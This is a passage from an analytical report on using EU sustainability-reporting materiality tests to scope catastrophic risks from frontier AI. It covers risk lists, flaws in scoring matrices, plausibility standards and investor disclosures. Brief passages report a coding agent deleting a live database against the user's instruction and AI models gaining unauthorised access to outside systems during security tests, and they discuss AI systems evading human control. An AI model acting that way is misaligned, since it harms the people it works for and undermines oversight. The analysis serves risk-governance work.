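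Paragraph 32 is also ambiguous. It directs companies to areas where material impacts are "deemed likely to arise". This could mean that companies filter by probability first, which would remove an improbable catastrophe before anyone considered its severity. It could also mean that companies should look wherever a material impact might exist, including one that is improbable but severe enough to be material. The second reading fits better with the rest of the standard, under which companies assess potential harm by severity and likelihood together. A developer using the method for scoping should explicitly adopt the second reading, because the first could eliminate most of the risks that safety frameworks exist to manage.

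A simple remedy is to require little evidence to add a risk to the list and more to remove it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) similarly recommends that developers track important risks they have identified even if nobody can yet measure them. Adding a risk to the list takes very little effort compared with weeks of testing, so there is no strong reason to be strict at this stage.

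### Misuse by customers and strangers

Much of the harm that worries AI developers would come from what other people do with their models. The impact test covers such harm because it extends along the whole value chain, from a company's suppliers to its customers and users. Under paragraph 39, the business relationships in that chain "are not limited to direct contractual relationships".

In one of the standard's examples, a bank lends money to a company that then contaminates land and water, breaching environmental standards it had agreed to. The harm is still connected with the bank through the loan. By analogy, a developer could not leave fraud committed with its model off the list merely because the fraudster had violated the model's terms of use.

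Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on their own computer, often without an account or any contact with the developer. The standard does not mention this case, but its wording appears to cover it, because the model is the developer's product and a connection does not require a contract. It is less clear how far the connection extends when a stranger removes the model's safeguards, retrains it on new data and passes it on.

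Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, treat where to draw this boundary as an open problem. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management for advanced general-purpose AI and found that reusing models across sectors blurs the line between producers and users. There is no standard way to list who depends on whom, or who is responsible where one company's system connects to another's. Frameworks for anticipating misuse are also still immature, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

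Barrett and colleagues propose a workable division of labour in which each organisation takes on the assessment tasks for which it has enough information or ability, or substantially more than others in the chain. A developer is usually best placed to test whether its model can help design a pathogen, while a hospital knows more about how its doctors use the model's advice. Both risks belong on the developer's list if they are reasonably foreseeable, even though the hospital would do much of the work of assessing the second.

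Under the ESRS, a company can use sector averages, estimates or generally available information instead of questioning everyone in its value chain. This helps developers of open models, who may have nobody to ask, but it also makes the list of risks depend on public records of misuse, which are patchy.

### A longer starting list

A developer that wants a better starting point than the ten ESRS topics can use the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it by searching for existing classifications of AI risk and extracting each risk they contained (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 types.

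The table lists all 24 types in shortened form. The right-hand column gives the closest ESRS topic, inferred from the wording of the standard's sub-topics.

| Domain | Types of risk | Closest ESRS topic |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | Consumers and end-users |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems | Consumers and end-users for privacy; none for attacks |
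| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | Consumers and end-users, in part |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and targeted manipulation | Affected communities, in part |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | Consumers and end-users, in part |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; races between developers; governance failure; environmental harm | Environmental topics for the last; workforce topics only for people who work for the company or in its value chain |
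| Failures and limits of AI systems | Goals that conflict with human goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare; interactions between AI systems | Consumers and end-users for unreliability; otherwise mostly none |

Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 types as a checklist in design reviews. The main benefit is breadth. The broadest classification in their review covered 20 of the types, but the average was 8, so a developer that started from a typical one would miss about two-thirds. Risks from interactions between AI systems appeared in 7% of the documents, and possible harm to AI systems themselves (AI welfare) in 3%. These percentages measure how often people have written about a risk, which may have little to do with how serious it is.

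A developer would still have to edit the list before using it for scoping. Cyberattacks and weapons share a single type, and the developer would have to separate them because the Code treats them as separate risks and because testing for malware and testing for pathogens require different experts. Some types also overlap. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, could count as both malicious use and a dangerous capability, so the developer would have to avoid assessing it twice.

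Working from all 1,725 entries would be impractical, and the number keeps growing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that an update in December 2025 added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. The detailed entries are more useful as prompts once a developer has chosen to examine one of the 24 types.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, offers a shorter alternative with five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, gradual effects on society, and catastrophic and existential risks. Five headings are easier to manage, but the last one combines loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. A developer could mark it as assessed after considering only one of these.

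The repository's list has gaps. Its search excluded documents in languages other than English and those about a single sector or a single kind of risk. Of the risks that the researchers could classify by timing, 62% arise after deployment and only 13% before it, so the list has fewer prompts about what could go wrong during training. The repository also does not record how likely or severe each risk is, and nobody has formally tested whether independent users would sort a new risk in the same way. Still, because the list of 24 types is fixed, outsiders can compare it with a developer's own list and ask about any types that are missing.

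### Harms without a precedent

A checklist contains only risks that somebody has already described. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that such lists can give a misleading sense of completeness, and their review explains why the obvious supplements are also inadequate. Databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attracted publicity rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Past incidents are also a poor guide to events that have never happened. Developers usually assess a model early in its life, but many harms emerge only after other companies have built it into products and large numbers of people use them.

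The review also finds that many developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They cover its surroundings less systematically, such as the tools it can use and how people gain access to it. A model that can write malware is more dangerous when it can also run the code and connect to other computers, and a list organised only by capability could miss that added risk.

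Older industries have techniques for open-ended searches. In a hazard and operability study, a team takes each part of a system and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to find departures from the design. For an AI agent, the team might use "more" to ask what happens if the agent has access to more files than anyone intended. In a fishbone analysis, the team starts with a harmful event, such as a citywide power cut, and works backwards through its possible causes. This can help with unprecedented harms because it does not require a past case. It is less suitable for harms that arise from feedback between many actors, such as when developers cut back on safety to keep up with each other.

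Neither Ziosi and colleagues nor double materiality solves the problem of finding unprecedented events. The ESRS assessment mostly sorts what a company already knows, so a developer would need its own search method. The developer should record what it searched, how, and under which assumptions, as Ziosi and colleagues recommend for any risk register, so that a later reader can tell whether it rejected a missing risk or never considered it.

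### When to reopen the list

Paragraph 34 requires a company to consider, at each reporting date, whether significant changes could affect its earlier conclusions and, if so, to review and update its assessment. Arendt notes that a company does not have to repeat the whole exercise every year if nothing significant has changed. Most companies nonetheless updated their assessments for the 2025 financial year. BDO's *EFRAG publishes 2026 ESRS reporting benchmark report* (2026), which summarises a study of 905 sustainability statements for that year, puts the share at 82%.

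A yearly check is too slow for AI models, since the largest developers release several a year. Suppose a developer's financial year ends in December and it releases a much more capable model in February. Paragraph 34 would not require it to reconsider the list until December, after customers had used the model for ten months. The standard describes due diligence as an ongoing practice but leaves it to other rules.

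The kinds of change in paragraph 34 suit AI well enough. They include changes in the company's activities, its business relationships, its understanding of impacts and the external environment. A developer could keep them and respond when they occur, without waiting for the reporting date. Applied to model development, they suggest that at least these events should reopen the list:

- The developer is about to decide whether to begin a major training run or deploy a model. Barrett and colleagues recommend rechecking risks at such decisions.
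- Tests reveal a capability or behaviour that the list did not anticipate.
- The developer plans to give a model new tools or permissions.
- A serious incident or near miss occurs, whether at this developer or at another.
- Customers begin using the model in a new setting, such as a hospital or a power company.

New permissions are easy to overlook because the model may not change. The World Internet Conference describes a case from July 2025 in which an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform then separated development databases from live ones. A review prompted by the agent's access to live data might have identified the risk beforehand.

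Most of these reviews could be short, covering only the entries the event affects and any new ones it suggests. Publishing a model for download calls for a fuller review first, because the developer cannot recall the copies if it later discovers an unlisted risk.

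## Scoring harm to people and the environment

Once a developer has listed candidate risks, it must judge how serious each one is. Under the ESRS, this is the impact test. For catastrophic risks, the result depends heavily on how the developer combines a harm's severity with its likelihood. The standards prescribe no formula, but many companies use one, and the usual formula works badly for harms that are very large and very unlikely.

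### What the impact test requires

EFRAG sets out the test in paragraphs 38 to 44 of ESRS 1. Likelihood matters only for harm that has not happened yet. If a chatbot's advice has led to an overdose, the developer considers how bad the overdose was, however improbable it seemed beforehand. If nobody has yet used the developer's model to attack a power grid, the developer considers both how bad such an attack would be and how likely it is.

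Severity depends on scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how widespread it is) and irremediable character (how hard it is to undo). Any one of these can make a harm severe, so the death of a single user could qualify, and so could a minor privacy breach that affected hundreds of millions of people. If a harm is already clearly severe, the company does not have to analyse all three factors.

Potential harm to human rights has its own rule, under which severity "takes precedence over its likelihood". The standard does not specify how companies should apply this rule when scoring risks, and they interpret it differently.

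A company assesses benefits separately from harms and cannot use them to offset harms. For example, a developer could not offset the risk that its model helps someone make a pathogen with the model's contribution to drug discovery. A company also cannot count obeying the law or repairing harm it caused as a benefit, although safeguards that already work can lower the harm's score. It can count reducing a harm that someone else caused, as long as it has no connection with that harm. A developer whose model repairs flaws in other companies' old software could therefore claim a benefit, but its claim would be weaker if criminals were using the same model to exploit those flaws.

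The ban on offsetting harms with benefits suits scoping well, because large benefits may be a good reason to release a model but do not make it less important to find out how dangerous the model is.

### From three factors to one number

EFRAG's *2023 ESRS Implementation Guidance IG1*, a non-binding guide to the earlier version of the standards, leaves each company to set its own thresholds. Companies can express likelihood in words such as "unlikely", as a percentage, or as a frequency such as once every ten years.

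Companies often score each factor from 1 to 5 and then combine the scores. Daato, a software company, labels each level (for example, scope runs from "limited" (1) through "concentrated" (2) to "global" (5)) and averages the three factors to get severity. *How we calculate impacts, risks & opportunities scores*, from the software company Coolset, uses the same average and multiplies it by likelihood if the harm has not yet happened.

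Large companies use similar methods. According to STRABAG's *Impacts, risks and opportunities*, the construction group adds up the three factors, multiplies the sum by a likelihood rating and converts the result to a five-point scale. Anything that scores 3 or more counts as material. adidas' *Annual Report 2024* describes an overall score from 1 to 5 with the same cut-off, but gives no formula for calculating the score.

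These examples do not show how common multiplication is. The closest evidence is in EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026), which covers 905 companies. Of these, 28% worked upwards from individual impacts, 67% combined this with judgements about whole topics, and 5% worked only from the top down. Nearly all therefore judged at least some impacts individually, though not necessarily with numbers.

Companies can even define the factors differently. STRABAG considers how many people or how large an area the harm affects when it rates scale, and its scope rating covers geographical spread. Two of its three factors therefore measure how far a harm reaches, and none clearly measures how badly it affects each person. If a developer used these definitions, a hundred deaths in one hospital could score lower than a brief service failure across Europe.

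Averaging also conflicts with the rule that a single factor can make a harm severe. Suppose a government agency's AI model wrongly flags a family for benefit fraud, and they lose their home for several months. A developer might score this 5 for scale, 1 for scope and 2 for irremediability. The average is 2.7, below a cut-off of 3, even though the harm to the family is very serious. Using the highest of the three scores would follow the standard more closely.

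Another problem is that the factors overlap. EFRAG notes in its guidance that graver and more widespread harms are often harder to remedy. Death scores 5 for both scale and irremediability, so only scope distinguishes one death from ten million.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has to score two potential harms. In Harm A, the model helps someone make and release a pathogen. In Harm B, hospitals rely on the model's faulty advice about drug doses.

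| | Harm A: pathogen | Harm B: faulty doses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 0.1% | 80% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 100 |
| Scale, scope, irremediability | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 2, 5 |
| Average severity | 5 | 4 |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 5 |
| Severity × likelihood | 5 | 20 |
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 80 |

Expected deaths are the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A has 125 times as many expected deaths as B, but a developer that uses a cut-off score of 10 out of 25 keeps B and drops A.

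This happens because the scales shrink differences in severity much more than differences in likelihood. B is 800 times as likely as A, which makes its likelihood score five times as high. A would kill 100,000 times as many people as B, yet this raises the severity score only from 4 to 5. With a cut-off of 10, any harm with a likelihood score of 1 will fail, even human extinction, because its total cannot exceed 5.

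Replacing the average with the highest factor does not help, because A still scores 5 while B rises to 25. STRABAG's formula gives a similar result. If its three likelihood ratings ("unlikely", "likely" and "very likely") count as 1, 2 and 3, A scores 1.7 out of 5 and B scores 4.0, so only B reaches the cut-off of 3. However, STRABAG gives priority to severity for human rights, so A might still qualify.

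The ESRS do not require a company to accept this outcome. EFRAG's guidance illustrates the test with a grid of severity against likelihood, and the company decides which cells count as material. In the illustration, an environmental harm with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood is material because its consequences would be catastrophic. A developer that treated deaths the same way would keep Harm A. But EFRAG presents this as one company's judgement, so another company could mark the same cell as immaterial.

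There are other reasonable measures of harm besides expected deaths. A developer might give catastrophes extra weight because a society may never recover from them, but that would be another reason to keep A.

### Why ranked scales cannot safely be multiplied

The formula has problems beyond this example. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 weaknesses of risk matrices, which are grids that combine ranked scores for factors such as likelihood and severity. The basic weakness is that ranks show only order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but it may be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad, so multiplying it by another rank has no defined meaning. Replacing "high" and "moderate" with 3 and 2 only makes the multiplication look reasonable. Probabilities and numbers of deaths can be multiplied because they have a true zero and meaningful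 ratios.

One of Krisper's examples uses a US military standard to compare two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The small spills get the lowest severity rating and are classed as a medium risk, while the weekly spill is classed as a high risk. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

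Several of the other weaknesses matter for catastrophic AI risks:

- The top class has no upper limit, so harms that differ by orders of magnitude can get the same score. Ten million deaths and a billion deaths would both score 5.
- If the likelihood scale starts at 0, one zero wipes out every other score. A developer that gave an untested risk a likelihood of 0 would remove it however severe it was.
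- A small change near a boundary can have a large effect. If someone moved Harm A's likelihood from 1 to 2, its score would double to 10 and reach the cut-off.
- People tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which is where catastrophic risks belong.

Krisper also cites earlier work showing that a matrix can produce results worse than random choice when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. AI risks may well fit this pattern, with the worst harms tending to be the least likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who studied the problem with public health data on tainted blood, accept that a matrix can help people discuss risks and separate high ones from low ones. A developer could use a matrix to organise its discussion, as long as it did not decide which risks to drop by multiplying their likelihood and severity ranks.

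Krisper would replace matrices with estimates of real quantities. Assessors would give a plausible range for each input, run many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, and compare the results with the losses they would tolerate. Ziosi and colleagues are more cautious about numbers, which can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. Their concern is justified, but a matrix score of 5 out of 25 also hides uncertainty, and it doesn't show how many people could die. A wide range at least shows readers how uncertain the assessors are.

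Following the Code would not prevent the problem because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, it lets signatories express their estimates as scores, matrices, probability distributions or other adequate formats.

### Adding scores instead of multiplying them

One fix is to use scales on which each step is a tenfold increase and to add the ranks, which is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Ten million is 10^7 and 0.1% is 10^-3, so Harm A scores 7 − 3 = 4. Harm B scores about 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, so A correctly comes first.

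Carmakers use a similar method. In the hazard analysis that Krisper describes, they add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, all on roughly logarithmic scales. Krisper objects that the boundaries between classes are vague and that a borderline decision can halve the work required to develop a product safely. The severity scale also has to extend far enough to distinguish the largest harms. If the top class began at 10,000 deaths, Harm A would get the same severity score as an event a thousand times smaller.

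*Integrating ESG and AI*, the 2024 framework for investors, was an early attempt to score the materiality of AI. It also uses addition, with the formula F = w₁R + w₂I + w₃S. R is the regulatory risk of a particular use of AI, with levels adapted from the EU AI Act. I is the impact on the environment and society, and S is how far that impact reaches. The three weights are all 1. A total of 2 or more means high materiality, at least 1 but below 2 means medium, and below 1 means low. Users can change these cut-offs and override the result.

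Because the formula is a sum, a low score on one component cannot cancel a high score on another. Suppose each component ran from 0 to 1. A use of AI with the maximum regulatory risk and zero for everything else would total 1, which is medium. Multiplying the components would give 0. Low scores can still keep a total down, though. This use would need another point from impact and reach to qualify as high.

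The framework's inputs are a bigger obstacle to using it for scoping. The impact component counts how many of nine environmental and social topics a use of AI affects. It leaves out topics where the effect is limited and counts the rest equally, however serious the effect. Eight or more topics make the impact high, and three or fewer make it low. A use that could kill thousands of people but affected only two topics, human rights and health and safety, would therefore be rated low impact, while a use with moderate effects on eight topics would be rated high. The count also includes benefits, which helps investors looking for opportunities but would muddle a test for harm. The formula has no component for likelihood, so it could not distinguish Harm A from the same harm at a probability of 50%.

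### Putting severity first

The human rights rule appears to keep Harm A on the list. Ten million deaths would affect the right to life, so severity would take precedence over likelihood. Coolset applies the rule by leaving likelihood out of the formula, which gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 4. Both would clear a cut-off of 3, and A would rank above B.

Leaving likelihood out is one way to interpret "precedence". A company could also rank harms by severity and use likelihood only to break ties, or it could set a lower likelihood threshold for more severe harms. STRABAG and adidas both apply the rule, but neither explains which interpretation it uses. For scoping, a developer would have to choose one and write it down, because requiring even a 1% chance would exclude Harm A again.

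The rule does not cover every catastrophe. An engineered organism that destroyed a remote ecosystem might violate nobody's rights, at least at first, so a developer could go back to multiplying scores. Putting severity first for all catastrophic harm, including harm to the environment, would be safer.

A more serious problem is that the rule can admit far too many harms. A translation app starting a nuclear war, however implausible, would score 5 on every factor, so if likelihood plays no part, the developer has to assess it alongside Harm A. Anyone could add such catastrophes indefinitely, and assessing each one would take time that specialists could spend testing for pathogens or cyberattacks. Severity-first scoring therefore needs a minimum standard of plausibility.

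### How plausible a catastrophe has to be

One possible standard is in paragraph 32 of the ESRS, which has companies use reasonable and supportable information. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) suggest another in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, where they recommend that organisations identify "reasonably foreseeable" impacts and not ignore extreme events or scenarios whose probability nobody can measure yet. Ziosi and colleagues review methods of expert judgement and causal modelling that a developer could turn into further standards. A minimum probability is another option.

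| Standard | What would keep a risk on the list | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supportable information | Reasonable evidence that the company can get without undue cost | A new capability may leave no evidence until somebody tests for it |
| Reasonable foreseeability | A careful developer could anticipate the harm | People disagree about what is foreseeable, and a novel event may not qualify |
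| Minimum probability | The chance is above a fixed level, such as one in a million | Nobody can reliably estimate such small probabilities |
| Expert judgement | Enough independent experts consider the harm possible | The result depends on who chooses the experts, who may share the same blind spots |
| Causal pathway | A written chain of steps leads from the model to the harm, and no evidence rules out any step | It favours well-understood risks, and a skilled writer can make an absurd chain sound convincing |

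Using expected deaths would still require a standard. A claim that an app had a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people would imply 800 expected deaths, ten times as many as for Harm B. But nobody can distinguish a one-in-ten-million chance of such an event from a one-in-ten-billion chance, so the claim could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The causal pathway seems the best starting point for scoping, mainly because outsiders can argue about particular steps. For the translation app, the pathway fails at the step where the app would need access to weapons or influence over the people who control them. For Harm A, someone would have to want to cause a pandemic, get help from the model that they could not easily find elsewhere, obtain the materials, make the pathogen and release it. A developer cannot dismiss the step that involves the model until it has tested the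 model, so Harm A stays on the list.

This works only if the developer has to show why a chain fails. If critics had to prove every step, the pathway would have the same weakness as supportable information. Loss of control would also need some leniency, because people may be unable to say in advance how a system more capable than they are would evade them. A developer could accept a less detailed chain for such risks, particularly if models had already shown some of the behaviour involved.

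### Estimating likelihood without a track record

Developers still need some estimate of a plausible risk's likelihood, if only to help decide how urgently to test for it. Ziosi and colleagues find that historical data are sparse or absent for many low-probability, high-severity risks, and that loss of control has no relevant history. Developers may need to rely on expert judgement, but researchers have done little to establish when it works for the most advanced AI systems.

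Waiting for a track record would not help much. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance each year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 90%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate is right, even though one implies ten times as many expected deaths as the other.

A more promising approach is to divide a scenario into steps and estimate each one. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method in which researchers choose representative scenarios and work out how often each step succeeds without AI. They then use test results to estimate how much AI changes these figures, and combine the estimates into an overall risk. Researchers have used it to model nine cybersecurity risks. The method suits cyberattacks because criminals carried them out long before they had AI, which gives researchers a baseline.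 Loss of control has no such baseline, so the estimate would rest much more on judgement.

Scoping often requires less precision than this. In the worked example, Harm A has more expected deaths than Harm B if A's probability is above 1 in 125,000. Experts who disagreed about whether that probability was 0.01% or 1% would still agree on which harm was larger. A developer could record the range of estimates and the probability at which its decision would change, which would also give outsiders something specific to challenge.

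The estimate needs to cover a stated period, because a 0.1% chance each year becomes about 1% over ten years. Barrett and colleagues include this build-up among the factors that could lead to catastrophe. A developer that considered only the year after release could underestimate the risk of a model that people will use for a decade, or one that anyone can download and keep.

### Harms spread across many people

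Some serious harms are spread across many people and events. Barrett and colleagues mention small harms that accumulate over time and correlated decisions that an AI system makes about large numbers of people. For example, a slightly biased hiring model might do limited damage to each applicant but affect much of a country's workforce.

The scope factor can capture such harms, but the result depends on how the developer groups them. Suppose that 500 employers use a model that slightly underrates older applicants. This is an actual harm, so its severity alone determines whether it is material. If the developer assessed each employer separately, it might score the harm 2 for scale, 1 for scope and 3 for irremediability. The average would be 2, below a cut-off of 3. If it assessed all 500 employers together, the scope score could rise to 5 and the average to 3.3, and the harm would be material.

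EFRAG's guidance supports the combined score by analogy. Under the guidance, similar impacts at several subsidiaries can be material together even if none is material on its own, provided that combining them is feasible and meaningful. A developer could apply the same principle to its customers. It would need to combine the impacts before scoring them, because 500 separate entries that each fell below the cut-off would all be excluded.

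Harm to institutions is harder to score. If AI-generated content gradually made people stop trusting any news, the scope could include almost everyone, yet the damage to each person might seem slight. Nobody would know exactly how much people would have trusted the news without AI, and several developers and media companies would have contributed to the decline. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that discrimination and harm to human rights are difficult to estimate clearly, even with qualitative methods.

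A company may respond to such difficulties by postponing the subject. adidas acknowledges that systemic risks related to biodiversity are important but did not make them a primary focus of its assessment, partly because there was no widely recognised method. It plans to fill this gap. If AI developers did the same, they would spend most of their effort on risks that are easy to measure and might never assess the gradual social harms.

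Barrett and colleagues offer a partial solution by rating effects on society as a whole as well as on individuals and organisations. The impacts they include range beyond individual harm to damage to democratic institutions. With a scale like this, a developer could judge directly whether losing a trusted press would be severe, instead of adding up millions of tiny losses. Two assessors could still disagree, so the developer would need to explain what it expected to change, such as how elections would work if voters could no longer agree on basic facts.

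## Scoring financial loss to the developer

A risk that scores too low on harm can still need assessing if it could cost the developer enough money. In one respect this financial test is easier to apply than the impact test, because losses are measured in money and a company can multiply them by a probability without the distortions of a five-point scale. But it is poorly suited to catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has, even when the harm to everyone else is far greater.

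### The European and American tests

Under paragraph 50 of ESRS 1, a company judges a financial risk by combining its likelihood with the potential size of its financial effects. For example, a 10% chance of a $2 billion settlement is an expected loss of $200 million. Under paragraph 48, such risks can come from the company's own impacts, as when users sue over leaked data. They can also come from its dependence on natural, human or social resources, which for an AI developer would include electricity, cooling water and skilled researchers, or from outside factors such as new regulation. The test also covers business relationships, so a developer would have to consider lawsuits against it arising from a hospital's use of its model.

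The financial test is worded less favourably to catastrophic risks than the impact test. It has no rule putting severity ahead of likelihood, even where people could die. Companies must also estimate financial effects using "likely scenarios/forecasts", which a developer could read as permission to ignore a pandemic with a 0.1% chance of happening.

American securities law uses a similar test. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact omitted from what shareholders are told before a vote is material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which concerned a company that had denied being in merger talks, the Court applied the same standard to people who buy and sell shares. It endorsed judging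 events that might never happen by both their probability and their size relative to the whole company.

Judging a loss against the size of the company makes sense for investors, but it is a poor way to decide which risks to assess. The same loss counts for less at a larger company, and the largest companies' products tend to reach the most people.

### Half of the incidents had no matching warning

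If harm to others eventually becomes a cost to the company, the company should mention that kind of harm in its filings. To test whether companies do this, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the companies' risk warnings into the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

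For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began, and whether it then disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately. They could check this for 1,901 incidents. Companies made disclosures both before and after 845 of them (44.5%), only afterwards for 99 (5.2%) and only beforehand for 7. They made no disclosure before or after the other 950 (half).

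Two language models did most of the sorting. A human coder checked samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages. Agreement with the main model was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate check, two coders reviewed 94 apparent matches and confirmed that in 89 of them the company's warning described the harm that had occurred.

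Matching by type favors companies, because a vague warning about AI errors can count as disclosure of a specific failure. Almost half of the valid matches rely on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Even when seven broad categories replace the 24 types, 42% of incidents have no matching disclosure. The figure is still 26% when a warning about any AI harm counts as a match.

The overall figure conceals large differences between kinds of harm, and most of them have changed over time.

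| Kind of harm | Never disclosed, all years | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 50% | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |
| System failures | 33% | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that affect groups or society | 60% | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

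Companies began to disclose many AI risks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but disclosure of social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power, has barely improved. The improvement elsewhere is also smaller than the percentages suggest. Incidents with a matching disclosure rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026, while those without one stayed at roughly 25 to 35.

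Differences in how much companies disclose do not appear to explain the gap. The researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and repeated this 1,000 times. By chance, companies would have disclosed the risk type beforehand for 29% of social system harms, but the real figure was 1%. The gap also appears within companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

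According to the researchers, companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. A car maker loses money when its driver-assistance system crashes, and people who suffer discrimination can sue, but nobody has an obvious legal claim for a general loss of trust in the news. Fraud fits this explanation too. When criminals run deepfake adverts on Facebook, the victims lose money, while US law largely protects the platform from liability. Companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 42% of fraud incidents.

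Company size seems to matter as well. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. One possible reason is that a single AI failure costs such companies too little for investors to care about.

The evidence is thinner for catastrophic risks. Cyberattacks and weapons are among the better-disclosed types, which supports the investor test. But misuse by malicious actors, the category that contains them, makes up 43% of all incidents and only 8% of those the researchers could match, partly because the databases often don't identify a company. The databases also depend on media coverage and contain no incident on the scale of an engineered pandemic.

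The study's most serious limitation is that it covers only companies registered with the SEC, which excludes 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic are both outside the sample, although the researchers link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The study therefore provides little information about two of the developers whose models are most likely to pose catastrophic risks.

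### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing evidence by filing for a public share offering on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the section's length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

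*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in the filing that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want to develop chemical or biological weapons. It described its safeguards as incomplete and acknowledged that people had already got round them.

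Anthropic presents these dangers as threats to its business, as the form requires. It says that if its models develop faster than its safety measures, the consequences are safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation, all of which could hurt the company. It also warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if "our own models do not cause such harm".

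The filing discloses more than the investor test usually leads companies to disclose. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage on AI's potential to "concentrate power and wealth" within and between countries. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' method, this would probably count as disclosing the concentration of power, which companies in their sample disclosed for only 2 of 40 incidents. Anthropic also reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, but companies in Allmendinger and colleagues' study reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves.

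Anthropic's filing alone cannot show that the investor test now captures catastrophic risk, because another developer could have the same dangerous capabilities and list far fewer risks. Anthropic is an unusual company. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. That duty resembles double materiality, but it applies to how directors run the company and does not specify which risks to test.

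Share offerings also encourage long lists. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies about to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. An extra warning does a company little harm, while a missing one could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic's list therefore includes the loss of key staff as well as threats to humanity. Readers cannot tell from it which risks the company considers most important.

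In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. The wording gives him some support, since "concerns have been raised" does not commit the company to any view. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more direct. According to Nolan, he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

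### A company cannot lose more than it is worth

The basic weakness of the financial test is that it misses any harm beyond what the developer and its insurers can pay for, because the rest falls on other people and never appears in the developer's accounts. In a passage of its filing that Nolan quotes, Anthropic also warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

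If a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 0.5% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $25 billion. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is at most 0.5% of that, or $0.5 billion. The financial test therefore counts at most one-fiftieth of the expected harm.

In general, if a harm of size *H* has probability *p* and the company is worth *W*, the expected harm is *p* × *H*, while the company's expected loss is at most *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W*. The table applies this to harms of different sizes, all with a probability of 0.5%.

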